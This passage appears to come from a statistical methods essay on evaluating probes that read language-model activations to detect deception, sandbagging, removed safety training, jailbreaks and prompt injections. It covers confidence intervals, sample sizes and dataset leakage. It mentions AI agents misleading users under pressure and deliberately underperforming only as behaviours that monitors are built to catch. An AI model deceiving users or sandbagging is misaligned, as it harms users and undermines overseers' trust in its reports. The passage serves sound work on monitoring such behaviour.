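The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which gave an AUROC of 0.9365 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, just below the minimum of 0.94 the researcher had set in advance. The formula gives a standard error of at least 0.014 for all 287 dialogues, so the shortfall of 0.0035 is no evidence that the true AUROC is below 0.94.

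Hanley and McNeil's formula treats the probe as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured the total error by simulating a linear classifier with 75% accuracy and comparing its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. With 100 examples, the middle 90% of errors extended about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for 100 independent right-or-wrong answers. He reports ranges of 15 points either way for 30 examples, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000.

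On a test set of the same size, a probe with 95% accuracy has narrower bounds than one with accuracy closer to 50%, because right-or-wrong answers vary less near 100%. In Varoquaux's simulations, bounds computed from the spread across cross-validation folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

### How many dialogues a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two finished probes with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93. It will score both probes on the same dialogues and use a two-sided test at the 5% level. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive dialogues, it needs about

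n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_A + V_B − 2r√(V_A × V_B))/(0.93 − 0.90)²

dialogues in each class. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. V stands for Q₁ + Q₂ − 2θ², which is 0.0508 for the first probe and 0.0356 for the second. The correlation r describes how closely the two AUROCs would move together over repeated test sets. Assuming r = 0.8, the team needs 160 honest and 160 deceptive dialogues.

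| Correlation r | 0.90 against 0.93 | 0.90 against 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 per class | 1,790 per class |
| 0.5 | 380 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 370 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 190 |

The assumed correlation changes the required sample size almost ninefold, so a calculation that leaves it out is of little use. The team can estimate r from a pilot study by resampling the dialogues and recomputing both AUROCs each time. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table that converts the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between their AUROCs.

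On the full roleplaying set, with r = 0.8, the team would have a 57% to 81% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, depending on which class has more scattered scores. For a gap of 0.02, the chance is 29% to 47%. These figures apply to claim 1, and claim 2 needs more data.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. On a single test fold with 17 honest dialogues, the standard error of the gap is at least 0.024, so only an observed gap above 0.047 counts as significant. If the true gap is 0.03, a study of this size will miss it more than three times out of four, and any significant result in the right direction will overstate the gap by more than half.

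The same effect may appear in brain imaging. Varoquaux collected accuracies from several reviews of studies that predict diagnoses from brain scans, and found that small studies tended to report higher accuracies than large ones. He suggests that noisy results and a preference for publishing successes could explain this, although larger studies may also include more varied patients.

### Detection rates at a low false-positive rate

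The 84 honest roleplaying dialogues are too few to verify a 1% FPR or to set a threshold for it. A probe with a fixed threshold and a true FPR of f has a (1 − f)⁸⁴ chance of flagging none of them, which drops below 5% only when f is above 3.5%. A probe that flags none could therefore still have an FPR more than three times the 1% target.

Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1% takes 299 independent harmless dialogues with no false alarms, because 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. With one false alarm, it takes 473.

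The false positive rate (FPR) is similarly uncertain when a team sets the threshold using a small sample of harmless responses. If the team has 1,000 responses and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true FPR will be between 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of such samples. With 100 responses and the threshold at the highest score, the 95% range is from almost zero to 3.6%.

This uncertainty matters more when the detection rate rises quickly with the FPR, and it can rise very quickly. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority. A language model then judged whether each agent's report misled the user. To test probes, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a small open-weight model and read its activations at layer 27.

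A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on an evaluation set with only 37 runs that contained such claims. It detected 7 of these runs (18.9%) at a 1% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The difference between the 1% and 2% results is 14 runs.

A stricter threshold can never catch more runs, but the share of runs it loses is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 24% to 54%. The thresholds add further uncertainty because they depend on a sample of harmless turns.

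Zhang and colleagues also used an unusual unit for the FPR. They set the thresholds so that 1% or 2% of single harmless turns would exceed them, but counted detections per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 1% rate per turn would flag 15% of harmless runs.

The AUROC suggests that the real figure is lower. At the 2% setting, the probe misses 43% of the runs with false claims, and any harmless run above the threshold scores higher than all of those missed runs. If the AUROC of 0.979 was calculated from the same run scores, at most 5% of the harmless runs (14 of 295) can be above the threshold. The threshold should be set on whole runs if that is what the monitor reviews.

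The study also tested a combined detector meant to catch concealment and evasive wording as well as false claims. It was tested on 39 positive runs, only two more than the simpler first probe, so the result provides almost no evidence about concealment or evasive wording. At a 2% FPR, the combined detector caught 14 of the 39, fewer than the first probe caught out of 37.

### Scores close to 1

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. This approximation becomes inaccurate near a perfect score. For example, an AUROC of 0.98 on 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues has a standard error of about 0.017, so the interval extends from 0.95 to 1.01, even though AUROC cannot exceed 1.

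Common methods for estimating uncertainty give a margin of error of zero when a probe gets a perfect score, even on a small evaluation set. If a probe catches 20 out of 20 deceptive responses, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the confidence interval is the single point 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of 20 successes also contains 20 successes. Similarly, the bootstrap and DeLong's test both give zero variance for an AUROC of exactly 1.

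In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often confidence intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 resamples.

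They recommend two replacements for a simple success rate. The Wilson interval for an observed rate p̂ from n examples is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Bayesian alternative initially treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the rate follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is exact in the sense that it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary.

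| Method | 95% interval for 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula or bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% |
| Beta distribution | 84% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83% to 100% |

The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the true rates come from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval generally did at least as well as the usual interval. A safety team that expects detection rates near 100% can also use the Wilson interval, which doesn't require a prior. For a result of 20 out of 20, the choice between the Bayesian and Wilson intervals hardly matters, as long as the team doesn't use the usual formula.

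AUROC needs a different correction because it is not a simple proportion. One option is to compute the interval for the logit of the AUROC, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert the endpoints back. For the AUROC of 0.98, this gives an interval of 0.90 to 0.996. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* covers this method and versions of the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for AUROC.

The logit is infinite when the AUROC is exactly 1, but a simple bound still works. The team matches each of the 17 honest dialogues with a different, randomly chosen deceptive one. All 17 of these independent pairs are ranked correctly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for 17 out of 17 starts at 0.80, so the true AUROC could still be well below 1. The bound is cautious because it ignores the other 24 deceptive dialogues.

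Small evaluation sets are an even bigger problem for comparing probes, because two excellent probes rarely disagree. The smallest number of disagreements that can give p below 0.05 in McNemar's test is six, and then only if all six favour the same probe. If probe A makes three errors on 58 dialogues, even a perfect score for probe B gives p = 0.25.

If both probes catch 20 out of 20, every paired difference is zero, and the usual interval for the gap again has zero width. Sampling from the two probes' Beta distributions and subtracting gives an interval of about ±13 percentage points. This method ignores the pairing, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it a reasonable and simpler substitute for their paired model. The paired model estimates the two success rates together with the correlation between the answers, and usually gives narrower intervals.

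Harder examples are more useful than a larger sample for comparing two probes that both score 0.99. More of the same easy dialogues will mostly confirm that both probes are very good.

### When each example is a whole model

Some detectors classify models rather than responses, and their evaluation sets can be tiny. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested a scanner that looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. The scanner measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's activations, and uses two thresholds to sort models into three grades. With each model held out in turn, it put 10 of 14 models in the expected grade.

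Accuracy on the 14 models was 71%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 42% to 92%. Seven of the models belonged in the top grade, so always guessing that grade would have scored 50%, which is well inside the interval. Running more prompts through each model would make its measurement more reliable, but the sample would still be 14 models. The models are also not fully independent, since nine belong to the Llama family.

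Messenger argues that two of the four misses should count as correct. One is a Mistral model labelled as safety-trained. The scanner gave it the lowest grade, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test. The argument is plausible and would raise the score to 12 out of 14, or 86%. But he examined the labels after seeing which predictions were wrong, and changing one label moves the accuracy by seven percentage points.

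It would be very hard to show that another feature set does better on these 14 models. Even a perfect scanner would disagree with this one only on the four misses, which gives p = 0.125 in McNemar's test. If a team instead compared continuous scores and counted which scanner did better on each model, the new one would have to do better on at least 12 of the 14 for the difference to be significant.

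The study also reports a correlation of −0.55 (p = 0.043) between the measured separation and the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. The standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation is −0.83 to −0.02. The rank correlation was −0.42 (p = 0.13). A sample of fourteen models can show that a relationship probably exists, but it is too small to estimate the strength of that relationship precisely.

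### Scarce training data and scarce test data

Training a probe on too few deceptive examples makes it worse and more dependent on which examples the team happened to find. Testing it on too few doesn't change the probe, but the team can't tell whether it is good or bad.

Probes can work with few training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For the five designs with the highest AUROCs, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

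The benefit did not clearly carry over from emails to spam text messages. On the text messages, the probes trained with extra negatives had an AUROC 0.012 higher than the balanced ones, but their detection rate at a 1% FPR was 3.1 points lower.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made most probes worse, apparently because they adapted to the style of the generated emails. SAE probes kept improving even then, while probes that compare a response with the average of each class got much worse. The ranking of feature sets can therefore depend on how a team augments its training data.

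Adding harmless or synthetic examples to a small test set does not give a more precise estimate of the detection rate on real positives. Harmless examples narrow only the interval for the false positive rate (FPR), and synthetic positives show only how well the probe detects synthetic positives. Zhang and colleagues sensibly added synthetic dialogues to the training data for concealment and evasion and tested only on real runs, but this left just two real runs of those kinds to test on.

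Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure gains of 0.05 because spam and dishonest answers are plentiful. They withheld positive examples from training to simulate scarcity, repeated this with ten random seeds, and tested every probe on a held-out set that was half positive. This design works well for claim 2 with a small training set because it measures how results vary with which few positives a team has.

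A team with ten real cases of sabotage has far too few to compare two feature sets on sabotage directly. If it trains on five cases and detects the other five, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its detection rate is 48% to 100%. The team would have to choose between the feature sets using a more common behaviour, such as ordinary lying, and assume that the ranking also holds for sabotage.

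## Correlated examples and datasets

The tests for comparing two pipelines all treat each dialogue as independent evidence. Safety datasets often break this assumption, because researchers write a few scenarios and generate many versions of each, or merge existing collections that each have their own style. A group of examples that are similar because they share a scenario or source collection is called a cluster.

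Clusters of related examples cause two problems. When they are split between the training and test sets, the probe's score is usually too high. When several related examples are in the test set, the score can be right on average, but its error bar is too small. Training the probe on other material, as Apollo did, avoids the inflated score, but the error bar can still be far too small.

### Keeping related examples together

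Suppose a team writes 25 scenarios, each either honest or deceptive, and has a language model paraphrase each one 20 times. In five-fold cross-validation with random folds on these 500 dialogues, each held-out dialogue has about 15 other paraphrases of the same scenario in the training data. A probe can then classify the dialogue using features specific to that scenario, even if those features are unrelated to deception. If the features encoded only the scenario's identity, the AUROC would be 1 with random folds and about 0.5 on new scenarios.

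The inflation can differ between feature sets. A classifier using several thousand activations can easily distinguish 25 scenarios, while one using 16 latents may be unable to. Pipeline A could therefore outperform pipeline B with random folds but underperform it on new scenarios.

Grouped folds prevent this. The team assigns five whole scenarios to each fold, so no scenario appears in both the training and the test data. The class balance then varies more between folds, and one fold might contain only one honest scenario. The team should therefore balance the classes as closely as it can without splitting scenarios.

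If all 25 scenarios appear in the same four prompt templates, grouping by scenario leaves every template in both the training and test data. To test on new scenarios and new templates at once, the team has to remove from the training data every example that shares a scenario or template with the test fold.

### The design effect

Grouped folds make the score honest, but the 500 held-out predictions still come from only 25 scenarios. Let σ² be the variance of one dialogue's result, m the number of dialogues per scenario, and ρ the correlation between two results from the same scenario. With n dialogues in total, there are n(m − 1) ordered pairs of different dialogues that share a scenario, and each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

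(nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²)/n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3 it is 6.7, so the 500 dialogues give about as much information as 500/6.7 ≈ 75 independent ones. At a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.8. A test that ignored the clusters would find a significant difference between two equally good probes about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

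The next table keeps the total at 500 dialogues and ρ at 0.3.

| Scenarios | Dialogues per scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.3 | 385 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

Writing more paraphrases of the same 25 scenarios adds little information. With 200 paraphrases of each scenario, the team would have 5,000 dialogues, equivalent to about 82 independent ones, and no number of paraphrases could raise this above 83.

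In a comparison of two probes, ρ is the correlation between their paired differences, which can differ from the correlation between one probe's scores. Pairing cancels the difficulty shared by both probes, which can make ρ small. But if probe A misses certain scenarios entirely and probe B catches them, ρ is large.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Real scenarios rarely have equal numbers of dialogues, and ρ is unknown. A clustered standard error needs neither. Write d_i for the paired difference on dialogue i and d̄ for the average. The estimated variance of d̄ is

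(1/n²) × Σ over clusters (Σ of (d_i − d̄) within the cluster)².

If the differences within a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and squaring it raises the variance. The formula reduces to the usual one if each cluster contains one dialogue.

Economists and survey statisticians have long used clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language model evaluations, where several questions often refer to the same passage of text. On some popular benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as those that treat questions as independent.

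Clustering can also change the result of McNemar's test. In the earlier example, the two probes disagreed on 20 dialogues, with B right on 14 and A right on 6. For each scenario, let D be the number of dialogues that favour B minus the number that favour A. A clustered version of the test divides the sum of the Ds by the square root of the sum of their squares. If all 20 dialogues come from different scenarios, the statistic is 8/√20 = 1.79, as before.

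Now suppose that 8 of B's 14 wins come from one scenario, and the other 12 dialogues each come from a different scenario. The sum of squares becomes 64 + 12 = 76, and the statistic falls to 0.92. B's whole lead comes from that one scenario, since the two probes are tied at 6 wins each on the rest.

For AUROC, the team can use the proportions from DeLong's test. It subtracts the AUROC from each deceptive dialogue's proportion and divides the result by the number of deceptive dialogues to get that dialogue's contribution. It does the same for honest dialogues, dividing by the number of honest dialogues. The team then adds up the contributions within each scenario, squares each total and sums the squares. To compare two probes, it subtracts one probe's contribution from the other's for each dialogue before adding them up by scenario.

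The cluster bootstrap is easier to program and works for any score. The team draws 25 scenarios with replacement, includes every dialogue from each drawn scenario along with both probes' scores, and recomputes the gap. If the team also retrains the pipelines for each resample, it must keep repeated copies of a scenario in the same fold, or the bootstrap will recreate the leak that grouped folds removed.

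### Few clusters

Clustered methods estimate the variance from the differences between clusters, so they become unreliable when there are few clusters. If the clusters are the same size and their averages are normally distributed, the formula above with the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% for 25 clusters, 10% for 10 and 15% for five.

The correction for this is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and to use a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With five clusters, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.78. The correction is exact only under the same assumptions, and it can fail badly when one cluster is much larger than the others.

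The bootstrap has the same weakness, since five clusters allow only 126 different resamples. A permutation test that swaps the labels "A" and "B" for whole scenarios does not need the normal approximation. In the McNemar example with one dominant scenario, it gives p = 0.61, while the clustered formula with a normal cut-off gives p = 0.36. But five scenarios allow only 32 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06, and the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level however many dialogues each scenario contains.

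### Honest and deceptive pairs

Deception datasets often pair an honest example with a deceptive one, creating clusters of two with opposite labels. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes on two such datasets. The version of the roleplaying dataset they used has 371 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive answer, for 742 examples. AI Liar has 27 scenarios and 54 examples. Both examples in an AI Liar pair contain the same assistant answer, and only the system prompt determines whether it is true or false.

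Both of the problems that clusters cause change when the examples in a pair have opposite labels. If a random split puts the honest member in the training set and the deceptive one in the test set, a probe that memorises the topic will predict "honest" for the deceptive member, so the leak makes the score too low. A nearest-neighbour classifier could get nearly every answer wrong if each example's closest neighbour is the other member of its pair. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers using pair-aware cross-validation, which avoids splitting the pairs.

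The usual error bar can also be too large. Suppose some topics raise a probe's score whether or not the answer is a lie. On those topics, the probe tends to classify the deceptive answer in a pair correctly and the honest one incorrectly, so its errors within a pair are negatively correlated. With ρ = −0.3, the design effect is 0.7, and 742 paired examples give about as much precision as 1,060 independent ones. Clustered standard errors and a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs account for this, but a correction that assumes a positive ρ would widen the error bar further.

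The best probe in the study reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the roleplaying pairs, with a bootstrap interval of 0.67 to 0.74. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives almost the same interval for 742 independent examples. If scores within a pair rise and fall together, an interval that accounts for the pairs would be narrower.

Researchers sometimes report how often the deceptive member of a pair scores above the other member. This rate can be much higher than the AUROC because comparing within pairs removes the differences between topics. Suppose topics shift the scores with a standard deviation of 2, other noise has a standard deviation of 1, and deception adds 2. The deceptive member then scores higher 92% of the time, but the AUROC is only 0.74. The AUROC better describes a monitor's performance because a monitor scores one conversation at a time, with no matching conversation to compare it with.

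Pairs are still useful for comparing activations with text. In AI Liar, every answer appears once in each class, so any classifier that uses only the assistant's answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe with a higher AUROC must be using the context.

### Holding out whole datasets

A dataset is also a cluster, because its examples share an author, a format and a way of assigning labels. Leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation (LODO) holds out one whole dataset in each fold and trains on the rest. Image recognition researchers have long used the same idea.

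Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the emails or tool results that an AI agent reads). Fomin collected 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two that shared a system prompt, leaving 17 folds. Six folds contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

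A logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. AUROC was also lower under LODO for three other models.

| Model | Five-fold AUROC | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

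This is probably partly because a probe can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. If every email from the Enron corpus is harmless, anything that identifies an Enron email also predicts the label. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% on SAE features. Random folds may therefore inflate the scores of SAE features more than those of raw activations.

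The single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five mixed datasets. When Fomin removed the 14 SAE latents that depended most clearly on particular datasets, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these latents cause the gap.

The leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) figures pool scores from 17 probes, which may not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 could therefore come from mismatched scales rather than worse ranking within each dataset. But 11 of the 17 datasets have only one class, so AUROC can't be computed within them.

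LODO can also be too optimistic when datasets resemble each other. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy had been higher under LODO because the probe trained on one collection when it was tested on the other. An audit also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, were exact duplicates across datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves copies of its prompts in the training data, so removing the duplicates would probably lower the LODO score further.

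### Raw activations against SAE features

Fomin also used LODO to compare feature sets on Llama 3.1 8B. Raw activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.912 (DeLong interval 0.911 to 0.915), and SAE features had 0.838 (0.836 to 0.841). The intervals are narrow because DeLong's test treats all 105,034 prompts as independent.

The paper gives the accuracy of both feature sets on each held-out dataset at a threshold of 0.5.

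| Dataset | Malicious | Raw | SAE | Raw − SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95% | 63.1 | 26.1 | +37.0 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 79.4 | 65.2 | +14.2 |
| Yanismiraoui | 100% | 55.8 | 41.9 | +13.9 |
| LLMail | 100% | 71.4 | 58.4 | +13.0 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 42.8 | 36.2 | +6.6 |
| 10k Prompts | 0% | 92.4 | 89.1 | +3.3 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 77.8 | 76.5 | +1.3 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 96.7 | 95.7 | +1.0 |
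| Dolly | 0% | 99.6 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| OpenOrca | 0% | 98.0 | 98.3 | −0.3 |
| SoftAge | 0% | 95.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |
| InjecAgent | 100% | 98.9 | 100.0 | −1.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 91% | 78.6 | 80.7 | −2.1 |
| AdvBench | 100% | 90.8 | 92.9 | −2.1 |
| Deepset | 37% | 77.7 | 80.6 | −2.9 |
| Enron | 0% | 82.6 | 85.7 | −3.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 69.1 | 76.6 | −7.5 |

The following figures are recalculated from this table and do not appear in the paper. Raw activations lead by an average of 4.1 points but score higher on only 8 of the 17 datasets. The differences have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, which gives the average a standard error of 2.6 points, so t = 1.62 on 16 degrees of freedom and p is about 0.12. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −1.3 to 9.6 points.

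BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, accounts for more than half of the average lead, which falls to 2.1 points without it. BIPIA is also the largest dataset, so its share grows when every prompt has equal weight. The lead is then 7.3 points, and almost three-quarters of it comes from BIPIA. The standard error of this lead is at most 0.2 points if the prompts are treated as independent, but 4.8 points if they are clustered by dataset.

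The recalculation has several limits:

- Accuracy at one threshold is not AUROC. On BIPIA, the best threshold for the raw probe was 0.01, so a different threshold could change the largest difference in the table.
- Eleven datasets have one class, and there the accuracy measures only detections or only false alarms. A probe that flags more prompts gains on the malicious datasets and loses on the harmless ones.
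- Any two training sets share 15 of their 16 datasets, so the 17 differences are not fully independent. The standard error from the corrected t-test would reduce t to 1.1.
- The raw activations come from layer 31 and the SAE features from layer 27.

The paper also reports results for raw activations at layer 27, and using them removes the last of these problems. The average lead of raw activations then rises to 5.0 points, with t = 1.83 and p about 0.09, and they score higher on 10 datasets. The evidence still leans towards raw activations on this model, but it is much weaker than the DeLong intervals suggest.

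The order reverses on Gemma 3 27B, where SAE features were 76.2% accurate and raw activations 68.3%. Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations is specific to Llama. For the other models, Fomin chose the layer by LODO accuracy itself, which adds a little selection bias. Llama's layer 31 was a default, and layer 27 would have scored 0.5 points higher.

On Llama 3.3 70B, whether raw activations or SAE features perform better depends on how the datasets are weighted. At layer 50, raw activations lead by 1.8 points when every prompt counts equally, but the same kind of recalculation puts SAE features ahead by 2.7 points when every dataset does. Nearly all of this reversal comes from InjecAgent, where the SAE probe caught every attack and the raw probe caught 28.7%. InjecAgent has only 1,054 prompts, so it barely affects the prompt-weighted average.

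### Tests over datasets

A t-test over datasets is sensitive to a single extreme result such as BIPIA's. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers. This test takes one difference per dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the sum of the ranks that favour A with the sum that favours B. BIPIA therefore gets rank 17 whether its difference is 15 points or 37.

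For the 17 datasets above, the ranks favouring raw activations sum to 95 and those favouring SAE features sum to 58. An even split would be 76.5 each, and p is about 0.4.

For three or more classifiers, Demšar recommended the Friedman test. It ranks the classifiers within each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. With N datasets, k classifiers and average ranks R_j, the statistic is

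(12N/(k(k + 1))) × (Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4),

which roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the result is significant, a follow-up test shows which pairs of classifiers differ.

Fomin also tested a small neural network, so the Friedman test applies. The network has the best average rank at 1.65, ahead of the SAE probe at 2.12 and the raw linear probe at 2.24. After a correction for ties, p is about 0.17, so the differences in rank are compatible with chance. Still, the raw linear probe has the highest pooled AUROC but the worst average rank, which is a good reason not to rely on either number alone.

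The choice of test matters just as much in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which mainly studies how typing errors affect probes. The paper reports LODO results for five probe designs on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. It isn't an independent check, because Fomin is a co-author and the 29 datasets include all 18 of the earlier ones.

One design, a linear probe, reads a single token. Another, MultiMax, reads every token of the user's message and picks out the highest-scoring ones. MultiMax's average lead, recalculated from the published accuracies, is 2.7 points, with a standard error of 5.3 and p about 0.6. But MultiMax is ahead on 22 datasets and behind on 6, and the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.02.

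The two tests disagree because they measure different things. MultiMax usually does slightly better than the linear probe, which the Wilcoxon test detects, but it occasionally does far worse. On InjecAgent it caught 6.6% of the attacks while the linear probe caught all of them, and on LLMail it caught 22.4% against 79.0%. A company worried about injected instructions should give those two failures more weight than 22 mostly small wins. Neither test can settle which probe is better for the company, because that depends on which attacks it expects.

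The study's results also support three different choices of best design, depending on the summary measure. Mean Linear, which averages the last 16 tokens, has the highest pooled AUROC, at 0.845. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the highest average AUROC within datasets, at 0.918. MultiMax has the highest accuracy, at 82.1%.

### Variation between datasets

David and colleagues report that accuracy under LODO had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in five-fold cross-validation. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for accuracy as a proportion and the second is for AUROC in percentage points, equivalent to 0.0001 on the usual scale. For the linear probe, the spread in AUROC was 0.164 across the seven mixed datasets under LODO and 0.0001 across random folds.

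Each random fold contains about 34,000 prompts from the same mixture of datasets, so scores will vary little between folds. Under LODO, the standard deviation across the seven datasets is 0.164, which gives the average AUROC a standard error of about 0.06.

The study weights each dataset's accuracy by its number of prompts. David and colleagues argue that an unweighted average would be dominated by noise in the smallest datasets, one of which has only 25 prompts, and would not describe any clear population. The noise argument is weak here because even with 25 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.10, much less than the spread of 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets. If the aim is to estimate performance on a new dataset, the best weights are therefore nearly equal.

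The point about populations is sound, but it applies to weighted averages too. The researchers capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts or fewer, so the weights reflect those caps rather than the traffic a deployed monitor would see.

Even the datasets can be hard to count. The study lists the same repository as the source of two of its 29 datasets, both of which consist of Python programming requests. Holding out one leaves closely related prompts in the training data. Every design reaches at least 99% accuracy on both datasets, which may reflect this overlap as well as how easy the prompts are.

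The August 2026 replication of Apollo's experiment on five smaller models shows the same problem with fewer datasets. The researcher trained a probe on each of three deception datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test) and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

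Those 30 results contain far less evidence than 30 independent experiments would. There are only six combinations of training and test dataset, and all five models read the same responses, which Llama 3.3 70B had written. If results for the same combination have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2 and the 30 results provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones. The true number is probably lower, because the six combinations share three datasets.

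Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging also pulled the average down to 0.468. Their AUROCs were 0.157 to 0.273, which means they consistently ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52. The bootstrap standard errors were 0.012 to 0.016, too small for chance in sampling dialogues to explain the reversal.

The reversal could still be specific to these two datasets. The roleplaying responses are free text, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Adding a second sandbagging dataset with free-text answers would be more informative than adding a sixth model.

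### Whether datasets are a sample

Statistical tests across datasets assume that the datasets are independent draws from some population, but researchers usually use whatever is available, such as popular Hugging Face datasets that work with their software. The result therefore describes datasets that other researchers chose to publish, and future attacks may differ from these in ways that no standard error can measure.

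Benavoli and colleagues also object to p-values because a standard test assumes that the researchers planned to collect exactly the number of examples they have. When researchers instead use every available dataset, the correct p-value would depend on how they would have chosen datasets in other circumstances. Nobody adjusts for this, because such intentions are too hard to formalise.

One response is to limit the claim to the datasets at hand. The claim that raw activations have a higher pooled AUROC than SAE features on these 17 datasets, in these proportions, does not require treating the datasets as a sample from a larger population. The DeLong intervals support this claim well for the probes that Fomin trained. But a team choosing features for a monitor wants to know how they will perform on new prompts, and this result helps only if those prompts resemble the 17 datasets.

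The other response is to treat the datasets as a random sample and the resulting uncertainty estimate as a rough minimum. The relevant range for a single new dataset is wider than the confidence interval for the average. If the 17 differences between raw activations and SAE features came from a normal distribution, the next difference would fall between −19 and +27 points with 95% probability. A team could therefore accept that raw activations are better on average and still have little idea which feature set will do better on its own traffic.

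More datasets would narrow the interval for the average but would hardly change the range expected for a new dataset. A study would need about 50 independent datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of 4.1 points with this much variation. Few behaviours in AI safety have that many. For deception, researchers would do better to build a few new datasets that differ in format, topic and kind of lie than to add examples to the ones they have.

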